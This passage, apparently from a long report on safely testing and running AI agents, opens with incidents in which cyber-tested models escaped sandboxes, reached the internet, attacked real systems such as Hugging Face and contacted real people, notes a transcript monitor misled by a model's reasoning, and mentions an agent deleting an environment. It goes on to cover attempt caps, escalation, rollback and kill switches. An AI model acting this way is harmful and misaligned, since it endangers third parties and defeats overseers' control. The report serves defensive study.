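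Anthropic had no such alert. It began searching its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. The two affected organisations it could initially reach had not noticed anything either. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The first search covered 141,006 runs but missed the January case. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

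### Blocking traffic and writing down the targets

A test needs a mandate just as production work does, and its scope should start with network access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the sandbox has no internet access. It may connect only to the model, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation.

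Checking the settings would have exposed the open connection at Irregular. It might not have helped OpenAI, whose machines had no direct connection but reached the internet through a service they were supposed to use. For such cases, Anthropic asks testers to have the model try to break out first, under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. OpenAI has barred its high-risk tests from both direct and indirect internet access, added two separate layers of network control, and removed the package store from the test environment.

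AISI is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges and will require a justification for internet access. Its other evaluations already had such controls. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, called their absence from the cyber ranges the most surprising part of the incident.

Anthropic also wants every prompt to list the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. It asks testers to phrase a boundary as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a claim about the environment. The instruction still applies if the model can in fact reach the internet, but a false claim that it has no access may lead it to conclude that whatever it reaches is part of the exercise.

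Some evidence suggests that such wording helps. OpenAI reran its test with the instructions and control software from its released coding product, which tell the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, the model's tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its previous level. Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead much less often. But these limits are still only instructions, and AISI's agents overstepped despite a prompt that named systems out of scope.

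A firewall can enforce the same list by allowing connections only to the addresses on it. A model that confuses a fictional company with a real one then cannot connect to the real one. Testers still need to check names, since somebody can register a matching domain after the tester has chosen a name. Irregular therefore plans to repeat its checks before each run.

Testers should also confirm that the agent can complete the task within its scope. In several of these cases, the trouble began after a file or target turned out to be unreachable, and Anthropic now requires this check. Staging copies often lack some of production's data or connections, so an operations agent tested there could easily be given a fault that it isn't permitted to repair. It needs a way to report that it can't make the repair and end the run, which the January model apparently lacked.

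### Stopping a run

Guidance on agentic AI from Australia's cyber security agency (ASD, 2026) includes live monitoring and a way to halt agents. Both are difficult in a cybersecurity test, where nearly everything the agent does looks like an attack. Irregular says the harmful actions occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. An operations agent should be easier to monitor. An agent repairing a test cluster rarely has reason to contact an outside address, so a monitor can end the run if the agent tries to.

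Anthropic has built a classifier for its own tests that sorts actions into allowed and forbidden. When it detects an attempt to escape or an unexpected internet connection, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. A separate monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. Network records are better evidence here because the model's reasoning does not change them.

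OpenAI now monitors the reasoning and actions of its models during training and tests. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the people it pages cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. Under that rule, the responders of 27 June could not have let the test continue just because they were unsure. But an agent could do a great deal in the hour these two steps can take, so an automatic stop is better for a clear breach such as an outside connection. OpenAI is working on a mechanism that ends a test when nobody responds. Based on its own reconstruction, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

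AISI is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions during a run. None of the three organisations announced a time limit on runs, although the evidence supports one. Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work per run, and a shorter limit might have ended some of those runs before the model reached a real system. A short test cannot measure what a model achieves over a long one, but this matters less for an operations agent, whose repairs are useful only if they come quickly.

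Affected parties also need someone to call. Hugging Face had evidence of an attack but could not tell that it came from a test. A tester could register a contact for its machines' network addresses and authorize that person to stop the run. OpenAI has promised to clarify who is responsible for notifying affected parties, and its review of outside testing covers incident notices, but neither provides a published contact that an outsider could find during an attack.

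### Suspending tests and resuming them

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, two days after taking the damaged package store offline. It had removed the shared credential from new tests and blocked the flaws it knew about. These repairs dealt with the last escape, but OpenAI had not established that they would prevent others. Agents found another way online on 8 July.

OpenAI's second suspension went further. On 20 July it blocked all runs of ExploitGym, the test involved. Five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. Each type of work now needs its own approval to resume, subject to conditions on the network, prompts, monitoring and review. Even lower-risk cybersecurity tests did not restart automatically.

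Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it first saw signs of internet access. By 31 August it had resumed internal tests with the new classifier and stronger isolation, and external tests under the practices it asks its partners to follow. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some stayed paused until a person could review them.

AISI stopped the related evaluations and disabled internal access to the most capable models. Its announcement describes the planned controls but does not explicitly require them to be in place before the evaluations resume. OpenAI's experience in July is a good reason to require this, and to require an attempted breakout as well.

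### Realism against containment

Irregular argues that a test without the internet is less realistic, because real attackers use it. AISI's results give this some support, since AISI had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way, and a sealed range contains no real people. But the people its agents contacted had not agreed to take part in a test.

A sealed replica can reveal more than this argument suggests. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in one exercise, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The results are hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to real systems.

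Testers can also replay a recorded incident. Anthropic restarted its models from chosen points in the original transcripts, sometimes with altered evidence. In the original run, its research model had stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, and Anthropic's July report presented this as an encouraging sign. In most of the replays the model carried on attacking, so the original run alone had made it look safer than it was.

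Testers could replay the metrics and logs from a past outage to an operations agent and compare its diagnosis with the known cause. The recording contains only the effects of the repairs that engineers made, so testers can't use it to find out whether a different repair would have worked. The agent can try other repairs in a replica of the system, where it is free to restart or reconfigure anything, but the replica may lack the traffic and unusual dependencies that caused the real outage.

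Supervised access to live systems provides those conditions. Anthropic will consider allowing internet access when an outside tester evaluates an unreleased model, but first wants to establish with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope.

The argument for live access is weaker for tests of operations agents than for cybersecurity tests, because the operator owns the systems and can copy most of them. A sensible order would be to test repairs in a sealed replica, then test diagnosis on recorded outages, and only then let the agent read production and propose changes to an engineer. Agents that need to download tools, which was AISI's reason for opening the internet, could use a store of approved packages instead, provided that the store cannot reach the internet either.

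## How many times may an agent try to fix a fault?

An operations agent with a narrow scope can still prolong an outage by repeating a repair that doesn't work. Every restart interrupts users again and delays the engineer who might find the real cause. An attempt cap, the largest number of repairs an agent may try on one fault, limits this harm. The right number depends on how much harm a failed repair does and how much the agent learns from it.

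### Failure as evidence about the diagnosis

A repair can fail even when the diagnosis is right, for instance because a restart timed out, or it can fail because the agent has misdiagnosed the fault. Each failure makes it more likely that the diagnosis is wrong, since a repair for the real cause would probably have worked by now.

An invented example shows how quickly this happens. The agent's diagnosis is right with probability 0.8. A fix works with probability 0.7 if the diagnosis is right and 0.05 if it is wrong, because a restart sometimes clears a problem nobody understood. Attempts are independent given whether the diagnosis is right. The first attempt therefore works with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.57.

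The first attempt can fail in two ways. Either the diagnosis is right but the fix fails (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24), or the diagnosis is wrong and the fix fails (0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19). After a failure, the diagnosis is therefore right with probability 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.19), or about 0.56, and a second attempt works with probability 0.41. Repeating the calculation gives the other rows.

| Failures so far | Chance that the diagnosis is right | Chance that the next attempt works |
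|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

After two failures, the diagnosis is more likely wrong than right. The chance of success falls this steeply because the fix is fairly reliable when the diagnosis is right. If it worked only 30% of the time in that case, three failures would lower the chance of success only from 0.25 to 0.20. Retrying makes more sense when a fix often fails at random.

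The independence assumption probably overstates how often an agent succeeds when it repeats the same command. If a restart fails because a configuration file is invalid, the next restart will fail for the same reason, so the true chance of success on the second try is well below 0.41.

### When another attempt is worth making

Let V be what a successful repair saves compared with handing the fault to a person now, and let C be the loss from one more failed attempt, including extra downtime and the delay in handing over. If the next attempt works with probability q, it is worth making when qV is greater than (1 − q)C, which is the same as q being greater than C / (V + C).

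Suppose a successful restart would save 20 minutes of outage and a failed one would add five. A restart is then worth trying only if its chance of success is above 5 / 25 = 0.2. The agent should make up to three attempts and stop before the fourth, whose chance of success is 0.12. It needs to consider only the next attempt because the chance of success falls each time, so if the next attempt isn't worth making, no later one is either.

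| C compared with V | Chance of success needed | Attempts allowed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 0.67 | none |
| Equal | 0.50 | 1 |
| Half | 0.33 | 2 |
| A quarter | 0.20 | 3 |
| A tenth | 0.09 | 4 |
| A twentieth | 0.048 | no limit |

The last row has no limit because even a wrong diagnosis leaves a 0.05 chance of success, which is just above the threshold. An agent that treats failures as almost harmless would therefore keep trying forever. C is easy to underestimate, for example by forgetting that a restart can erase the evidence an engineer needs. A fixed cap on attempts protects the service when C is set too low.

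### Evidence gathered between attempts

So far the agent has learned only that its attempt failed. A competent agent would look at the logs again before its second try. Suppose it runs a check that is positive 90% of the time if the diagnosis is right and 20% of the time if it is wrong. After one failure, the next attempt works with probability 0.60 if the check is positive, slightly better than the first attempt, and 0.14 if it is negative. With the threshold at 0.2, the agent should continue in the first case and drop the diagnosis in the second, although it has failed once in both.

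The agent could then try another diagnosis. If the new diagnosis is right with probability 0.6, a fix based on it works with probability 0.44. That is better than repeating the original fix without new evidence.

If new evidence can raise the chance of success again, an agent that looks only one attempt ahead may stop too early. A quick check may be worth running even when another repair is not. The operator's mandate could allow a second attempt only if the agent cites evidence it did not have before the first. However, a language model can nearly always produce a new explanation, so this condition should supplement the cap on attempts, not replace it.

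### Delays, caps, rate limits and circuit breakers

Conventional automation has faced the same problem for years. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running applications across many machines, restarts failed programs without AI. It runs programs in containers, which it groups into units called pods. Its restart rules differ for long-running services and one-off tasks.

By default, Kubernetes restarts a service's container every time it stops. According to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, the first restart is immediate and later ones wait 10, 20 and then 40 seconds, with the delay doubling up to a maximum of five minutes. The number of restarts has no limit, and the documentation's sample output shows a pod with 200 restarts in 57 hours. The delays do not fix the fault, but Kubernetes' design document *KEP-5593* explains that they keep a failing container from using up resources needed by the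 program that manages all the containers on its machine.

Kubernetes' *Jobs* gives a default limit of six retries for a one-off task, called a Job. The delays before retries start at 10 seconds and double each time, up to a maximum of six minutes. Six retries add about ten and a half minutes of waiting, after which Kubernetes marks the Job as failed. The documentation recommends a limit for cases such as a logical error in the configuration, which retrying will not fix. An agent's repair resembles a Job more than a service, because it should either succeed or stop.

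These figures come from the documentation of July and August 2026, just before Kubernetes (2026) released version 1.37 on 26 August. Operators can change the figures by setting a different retry limit for a Job or a shorter maximum delay between container restarts on each machine.

Some repair attempts fail without testing the diagnosis. Kubernetes' *Handling retriable and non-retriable pod failures with Pod failure policy* describes how to keep a Job from failing when the cluster removes its pod, and how to avoid retrying errors that will recur. An agent's count of repair attempts could make a similar distinction. If the connection dropped before a restart command arrived, the agent has not tested its diagnosis. It must first confirm that the command did not run, because a lost reply looks much like a lost command.

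A cap on each fault also misses failures spread over several services. Suppose an agent fails once on each of five services within an hour. No service reaches a cap of two, but the five failures together suggest a shared cause, such as a network fault or an agent that has started to diagnose badly. A circuit breaker, which sits outside the agent and halts it when it passes a set limit, can count failures across all services. At Google, Papapanagiotou and colleagues require circuit breakers and rate limits specific to agents, to prevent runaway loops and excessive use of resources, but they publish no thresholds.

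| Mechanism | What it limits | When the agent can act again | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt cap | Repairs on one fault | After a person decides | Failures spread over many faults |
| Growing delay | The speed of retries | After each wait | A loop that runs slowly for days |
| Rate limit | Changes in a period, across all faults | When the period allows another change | A harmful action that happens rarely |
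| Circuit breaker | All the agent's actions, once failures or damage pass a limit | After a reset | Harm done before it trips |

The four work best together. A delay gives a repair time to take effect, a cap ends the series of attempts, and a rate limit slows an agent that is working on many faults at once. Having a person reset the circuit breaker seems safer than resetting it automatically, because a timer would reset it whether or not anyone had found out why the failures occurred.

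### The same fault under a new alert

A cap on repair attempts fails if the counter resets too easily. Suppose prod-api, the web service in the sample mandate, leaks memory and triggers an alert every four hours. The agent may restart it once per alert. Each restart clears the alert, but when memory fills up again the monitoring software opens a new one with a new number, so the agent may restart the service again.

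| Time | Alert | Restarts on this alert, if allowed | Restarts of prod-api in 24 hours, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 04:00 | B | 1 | 2 |
| 08:00 | C | 1 | 3 |
| 12:00 | D | 1 | 4 |

With only the cap per alert, the agent restarts the service six times a day without breaking a rule. The sample mandate also limits it to two restarts in 24 hours, so it stops at 08:00 and calls in an engineer, who can look for the leak.

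The increasing delay between container restarts has the same weakness. Kubernetes resets it once a container has run for ten minutes without trouble, and treats the next crash as the first. A container that crashes every eleven minutes therefore gets an immediate restart each time. Kubernetes' *KEP-5307* mentions the related risk that frequent restarts may hide the underlying problem.

The limit should count attempts made in the past 24 hours. If the count reset at midnight instead, an agent limited to two restarts a day could make two at 23:30 and two more at 00:10. The operator should attach the counter to the service rather than the pod, because Kubernetes gives each replacement pod a new identifier, which would restart the count at zero. The counter should also include every kind of change to the service. Otherwise the agent could use up its restarts and then redeploy the same version,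 which has much the same effect.

Counting repair attempts by service means that two unrelated faults on one service share the same allowance, so the second may reach an engineer sooner than it needed to. An unnecessary call at night is unpleasant, but probably less harmful than a day of restarts that hide a leak.

### STRATUS and the undo rule

A failed repair may also leave the system harder to fix. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that reverses a failed attempt before it tries again. STRATUS uses separate agents to detect a failure, diagnose it, repair it and undo the repair. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access.

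STRATUS's central rule, "transactional no-regression", is based on database transactions. The repair agent groups up to 20 commands into one transaction. Before the first command, STRATUS records the starting state and its severity, a weighted sum of active alerts, breaches of service targets and unhealthy machines. A complete crash counts as infinitely severe. After the last command, STRATUS measures severity again. If the system has crashed or severity has risen, the undo agent restores the starting state; otherwise, the changes stay.

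In one example from the paper, moving work off a machine raises severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, and STRATUS keeps the result. In another, a faulty software image raises severity from 15 to 30, and STRATUS returns the system to 15. The paper proves that severity never exceeds its initial level in any state that the other agents see between transactions. This guarantee does not protect users, who experience the severity of 30 while the transaction is running.

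The proof needs three assumptions:

- Only one agent changes the system at a time. STRATUS enforces this among its own agents with a lock, which would not stop an engineer or another tool.
- Undo restores the recorded state exactly.
- No transaction exceeds 20 commands. The authors chose this number after finding that success rates levelled off at about 15 steps.

The argument also assumes that the system doesn't change while the agents are only reading it. A real fault can spread during an investigation, so severity could rise above its starting level even if every repair were harmless.

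Before each change, STRATUS records the state of only the affected Kubernetes object, such as a deployment's configuration, and places it on a stack. It undoes changes by restoring these states, most recent first. This works because Kubernetes continually adjusts the running system to match a recorded configuration.

STRATUS blocks actions that it cannot undo, such as deleting a namespace, which holds a group of resources. It can also make some actions reversible, for instance by moving a file to a backup volume when the agent tries to delete it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may miss some destructive commands, and that data inside an application and interactions with outside systems may need more than a rollback. Nobody can recall a sent email or restore data that a restarted program held only in memory. *AstronOS* (2026), a design for running agents over long periods,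 requires separate handling for effects that outside tools have already produced. The action must be safe to repeat, or a second action must compensate for it.

### What retries and undo contributed

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two benchmarks that inject faults into small test clusters. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab (69%) and 9 of 18 in ITBench (50%). The benchmarks' own reference agents, using the same model, solved 46% in AIOpsLab and 9% in ITBench. With two weaker models, STRATUS solved between 19% and 28% of the problems.

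The authors then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version of STRATUS, with GPT-4o | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 solved | 9 solved |
| Retry without undo | 3 solved | 9 solved |
| One attempt only | 2 solved | 2 solved |

Retries helped on both benchmarks, but undo helped only on AIOpsLab. Chen and colleagues explain that in eight of the ITBench problems, restarting the affected pods removed the injected fault. The agent therefore had little damage to undo in those cases. They acknowledge that restarts may not fix persistent faults in real systems. On AIOpsLab, retrying without first undoing the failed repair solved only one more problem than a single attempt.

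These results are consistent with the diagnosis calculation, in which a second try is worth less than the first, because STRATUS gained new evidence between tries, and new evidence raises the chance of success. After a plan failed, STRATUS restored the system and used what it had learned from the failure to try a different plan. In one AIOpsLab problem, the first check found every pod running but 115 of 117 test requests failing. The agent investigated further, found that a service was running the wrong program, and corrected it.

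STRATUS allows up to nine retries. It used at least one in more than 80% of the AIOpsLab problems and at least five in more than 30%. An operator should not copy the limit of nine into a production mandate, because failed attempts on a test cluster affect no customers, and STRATUS took an average of 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with just under four for the reference agent.

The evidence is also limited. It covers only 13 problems, and the success rate fell from 69% to between 33% and 56% with a higher temperature, which makes the model's output more random. The GPT-4o version tested dates from August 2024, so a current model might need fewer retries. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review that classes the STRATUS rule as a rollback mechanism, notes that evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

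### Three attempts in SHIELDS

Hardening, the work of closing security gaps in a computer's settings, offers some evidence for a much lower cap. *SHIELDS* (Hamara, Horne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scans a Linux machine against a US Defense Department security checklist and repairs what the scan finds. Two reviewing agents must approve each fix before it runs, and the scanner then rechecks that item. If a reviewer rejects the fix or the scan still fails, the system uses the feedback in its next attempt.

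SHIELDS allows three attempts per finding by default. Hamara and colleagues chose this limit after further attempts brought diminishing returns in preliminary experiments. They also tried repeating the whole pass through the findings, and the fourth and fifth passes typically fixed nothing more, though they give no detailed figures. In the main experiments, with six language models and three virtual machines, most fixes came in the first pass, and in some cases the second and third added none. However, one model on the smallest machine fixed roughly the same number in each pass. The highest repair rate was 73%.

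A cap based on diminishing returns ignores the harm a failed repair can do. Every experiment started from a clean copy of the machine, so a bad fix harmed nobody. On a production server, where an incorrect setting could lock users out, the stopping rule might allow only one attempt. SHIELDS has no formal rollback system yet, but its developers plan to add one. It excludes changes to disk partitions and file systems from automatic repair, because a mistake there could stop the machine from booting.

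"Three attempts" can mean different things. SHIELDS allows three, and a fix that its reviewers reject uses one up even though the machine has not changed. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), a design for restarting parts of a service safely, also allows three, but counts only plans that a checking program rejects before they run. A mandate should count executed changes separately from rejected proposals, because executed changes affect users, while rejected proposals mainly take up time.

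### Trying a repair in simulation first

Another way to limit the harm from a failed repair is to simulate the repair before trying it on the live service. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called GuardedAct that does this. A language model proposes a ranked list of repairs, chosen from restarts, drains, traffic shifts, rate limits and configuration rollbacks. GuardedAct then tests each one on a simplified replica that replays the last five minutes of measurements.

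The simulation estimates the blast radius, called B. For every service within three steps of the target, GuardedAct multiplies its share of traffic by the fraction of simulated time for which the repair would degrade it, then adds up the results. It combines B with a reversibility score r to give a rollback confidence:

RC = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for that incident. GuardedAct executes a repair automatically if RC is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person. A restart has an r of 0.10, so the restart with the largest blast radius scores 0.10 and goes to a person. A configuration rollback has an r of 0.90 and can never score below 0.90, so GuardedAct executes it automatically however much damage the simulation predicts.

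Comparing B across proposals creates a second problem. The least dangerous proposal can pass even when all of them are dangerous, and a restart that would cause slight disruption fails if it is the only proposal. An absolute limit on B would correct both errors.

Cai and colleagues injected five kinds of fault into a test application that imitates a social network, with 100 trials of each.

| | Model acts directly | Fixed runbook | Model limited to the five actions | GuardedAct |
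|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that recovered within five minutes | 64% | 66% | 78% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services degraded by the repair | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Successful rollbacks when needed | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

Simulation added about eight seconds per action, a worthwhile delay to avoid a failed repair. But GuardedAct sent about a third of its actions to people, while the other methods sent none, so the comparison partly measures the value of human review. GuardedAct's rollbacks also failed one time in ten. STRATUS assumes undo always works, and this result suggests operators should test that assumption for each type of action.

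Cai and colleagues report two findings on the threshold that are hard to reconcile. Lowering it to 0.3 raised recovery to 94%, with more harm to other services, but removing it cut recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points. Removing the threshold amounts to setting it at zero, so it should have a similar effect to lowering it. They recommend a value between 0.55 and 0.70, at which 28% to 50% of actions went to people.

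GuardedAct reduces the harm from a failed attempt but does not make the diagnosis more reliable. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that it can still execute a repair that looks safe in simulation but targets the wrong service. An operator would also need to cap the number of attempts, because a harmless but useless repair could otherwise pass the simulation test repeatedly.

### Google's retry loop

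After Google's AI Operator attempts a mitigation, it waits for a predefined period. If the alert has cleared by then, it finishes. If the incident continues, it investigates again and forms a new plan. This is consistent with the diagnosis calculation, because the agent looks for new evidence before it makes another change.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not state how long the wait is or give a maximum number of attempts. AI Operator hands over to a person when it finds no root cause or when the situation falls outside its safe operating boundaries. Those boundaries, or the circuit breakers that Google requires, may include a cap on attempts, but this is not clear from the published description. An agent that found a new and plausible cause after every failure would not trigger the handover rule for unknown causes.

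The gap matters most for the minor incidents that AI Operator handles at L3, because in critical operations an engineer can stop further repair attempts by refusing a proposal. The L3 arrangement is harder to interpret because Google's autonomy scale lists trying alternative mitigations after a failure as an L4 ability.

An operator who adopts this loop should limit the number of attempts. With the invented probabilities above, and if a failed attempt does a quarter as much harm as a successful one prevents, the limit would be three attempts on the same diagnosis. For a service whose restarts interrupt many users, the limit might be one. The count should cover all changes to the service over a rolling window. When the agent reaches the limit, it should stop and give the on-call engineer a record of what it tried.

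## When should the agent hand the problem to a person?

A cap on repair attempts ensures that an agent eventually calls a person, but the agent should often call sooner. If the first restart makes a service worse, or the only repair left is to delete something, an engineer should decide what to do next, even if the agent has attempts left. In this handover, which operators call escalation, the agent passes the problem and the evidence it has gathered to somebody with the authority to decide.

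### Six triggers for escalation

| Trigger | Why a person should decide | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has reached its attempt cap | Repeated failure suggests a wrong diagnosis | A counter outside the agent |
| Evidence is missing or out of date | The agent would be guessing, or repairing a state that no longer exists | A list of required checks, and the age of each reading |
| The action is irreversible | Nobody can correct a mistake afterwards | A list of such actions, backed by account permissions |
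| The target is critical | Even a short interruption is costly | A label that the owner puts on the service |
| The system gets worse after an action | The action may be the cause | Users' failed requests before and after |
| The situation is outside the mandate | The owner never agreed to let the agent act here | Permissions in part, otherwise the agent's own judgement |

The evidence trigger would have stopped Microsoft's agent from shutting down a virtual machine after only three of its five safety checks. Evidence can also go out of date while a proposal waits for approval. LegalZoom, an online legal services company, therefore rechecks the system's state before applying an approved change.

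Operators seem especially wary of irreversible actions. TechTarget's *Datadog shops* reports that Junghun Kim, an engineer at the games publisher Krafton, said in June 2026 that AI can still make wrong judgements during incidents and that the risk is too high when an action is hard to roll back. Krafton's agents help with diagnosis and documentation but do not replace the responder. The company's average repair time has still fallen from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, which Kim credits to the incident platform his team built before adding AI.

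TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* recounts a Financial Times report, based on anonymous sources, that linked a December 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business to its coding agent Kiro, which had decided to delete an environment and create it again. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and neither confirmed nor denied that the agent took this irreversible step. It now requires peer review for production access.

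If a service gets worse after a repair, the agent should hand the problem to a person. The repair may not be the cause, but the agent may be unable to tell. The research system STRATUS undid such repairs and tried again, which was reasonable on a test cluster. In production, the agent should undo the change if it can do so safely, and then attempt no further repairs.

### Can an agent tell when it needs help?

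Some engineers would leave most of these decisions to the agent. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that an agent should be the first responder to every alert, with a tool for paging a person when it meets something new. Operators set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, he says, so they ignore weak signals such as a 3% rise in the slowest response times. An agent could examine all of these signals and fix what it can, often by writing a code change for an engineer to accept or reject. Tane is building a company on this idea.

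LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes three agents already in use that go from an alert to a proposed code change without routine human involvement.

A day after Tane's article, Hochstein (2026) replied in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that an agent may not recognise the incident it can't handle. He expects agents to resolve many faults, but predicts that one day they will attempt a repair that makes a complex fault worse, and that people will join only after several failures. Those people will have to understand the original fault and everything the agents did to it, perhaps while the agents are still making changes.

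Hochstein cites the loss of Air France flight 447 and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as failures that complex control systems contributed to. His evidence that AI agents behave unexpectedly is the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a cybersecurity test, so his scenario remains a forecast. A limit on repair attempts would shorten the period he worries about, and a stop control like Google's "Red Button" would save engineers from having to fight the agents.

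The experience of Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, supports both men. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at QCon London, he describes a rise in server errors on New Year's Eve. Claude traced the errors to requests containing exactly 22 images, found about 200 accounts sending them, then found roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way and concluded that the cause was fraud. Palcuie says he would have treated the errors as an ordinary bug and not called the team that handles account abuse.

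Claude does worse with another recurring fault. Anthropic's servers keep a cache of intermediate results to avoid processing the same text twice. When they lose the cache, they must reprocess many prompts, and the number of requests shown on the graph roughly doubles just as errors appear. Claude interprets this as a surge in demand and recommends more servers. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times. Adding the correction to Claude's instructions helps with this case, but he expects Claude to confuse correlation with cause in others.

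Palcuie says Claude cannot take over on-call work. Anthropic's *Claude on call*, from another part of the company, presents Claude as the first responder for the systems that build and test code. In one case, about 44 tests had stopped running, and Claude found that they had disappeared when someone turned on a feature flag that morning. The two accounts are compatible because a broken test pipeline mainly delays engineers, while a production fault affects customers.

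The cache fault is a problem for Tane's rule, because an agent that is confident in a wrong diagnosis has no reason to page anyone. The service's owner could instead require specific evidence for each type of repair. Before adding servers, an agent would have to show that the cache was intact, and software would send the case to an engineer if the cache reading was missing or abnormal.

### Acting, waiting, doing nothing or escalating

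*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) treats escalation as one of the agent's ordinary choices. At each step, the agent can carry out a proposed repair, wait for more evidence, deliberately do nothing, or escalate.

The mathematical model is a constrained Markov decision process, which describes a series of decisions that earn rewards while some cost must stay below a limit. The aim is to resolve as many incidents as possible while keeping false remediation, meaning repairs that fail or make matters worse, within a budget that the operator sets. In symbols, the system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that will

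maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

where sₜ is the state of the system at step t, aₜ is the action chosen, E is the expected value and γ is a factor that gives later steps less weight. The reward r is +1 for a repair that resolves the incident, 0 for a partial repair or an escalation, and −κ for a failure, where κ is a positive number. The cost c records false remediations, and ε is the budget for them.

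Without the budget, the agent would act too readily. In a single decision, a repair that succeeds with probability p and fails with probability f has an expected reward of p − κf, while escalation earns 0. If κ is 1, a repair with a 50% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure has an expected reward of 0.1, so the agent would try it. A budget of 0.10 prevents the agent from routinely attempting such repairs.

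Before comparing the proposed repairs, the system scores each one on three kinds of risk:

- Blast radius is the average chance, across all services, that the repair disturbs a service's health measurements within 60 seconds. A model estimates it by following the dependencies between services up to three steps from the target.
- Irreversibility is 1 − ρ, where ρ is the predicted chance of a successful rollback within a time limit.
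- Uncertainty is the amount by which five separately trained models disagree about the outcome.

Each score has its own threshold, and failing any one rules out the repair. In an example from the paper, restarting a database and clearing a cache both have a 70% chance of success, but the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing the cache has scores of 0.10 and 0.98. Separate thresholds avoid the flaw in GuardedAct's combined score, which allowed any easily reversed action.

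The uncertainty score is less reassuring, because five models that learned from the same records can share a mistake and agree on a wrong answer. The score could miss an error like Claude's reading of the lost cache.

From the repairs that pass, the system picks the one with the highest estimated value, based partly on the outcomes of similar past incidents. An escalation gate then estimates the benefit of calling a person:

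τ = σ(w · φ(s) + b₀)

φ(s) lists five facts about the situation: how busy the on-call engineers are, how important the service is to the business, how severe the incident is, how certain the diagnosis is, and how central the service is. The weights w and the constant b₀ come from training, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The system carries out the repair only if its value exceeds τ. If no repair passes the risk thresholds, the system escalates or waits.

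One of the test incidents was a network fault on a payment service. A runbook would have restarted the service, which could have corrupted payments in progress. The restart's irreversibility score was 0.59, above the threshold of 0.55, so the system rejected it. Draining the service's connections passed all three checks, and its value exceeded the gate's threshold of 0.38, so the system did it without calling anyone. The incident ended in 52 seconds.

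### The Train Ticket experiment

Dai and colleagues tested the system on Train Ticket, a practice application made of 41 small services. They injected 11 kinds of fault and ran each repair in a separate copy of the application. This gave them 8,320 decision records from 1,664 events, of which they kept 15% for the final test.

| Method | Incidents resolved | False remediation | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
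| Language model without a risk gate | 0.724 | 0.214 | 0% |
| Fixed runbook | 0.761 | 0.183 | 0% |
| Full system with a fixed escalation threshold | 0.779 | 0.124 | 43.8% |
| Full system | 0.786 | 0.112 | 36.5% |

The full system made fewer mistakes than the version with a fixed threshold and also called people less often. With both versions set to escalate about 34% of cases, false remediation was still lower in the full system (0.114 versus 0.141). The gate therefore seems better than a fixed threshold at selecting which cases to escalate.

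The comparison with the runbook is harder to interpret because "incidents resolved" includes those a person resolved after an escalation, and the runbook never escalated. When the budget was tightened to 0.05, escalation rose to 48.2% and the resolved share rose to 80.3%, probably because more incidents went to people.

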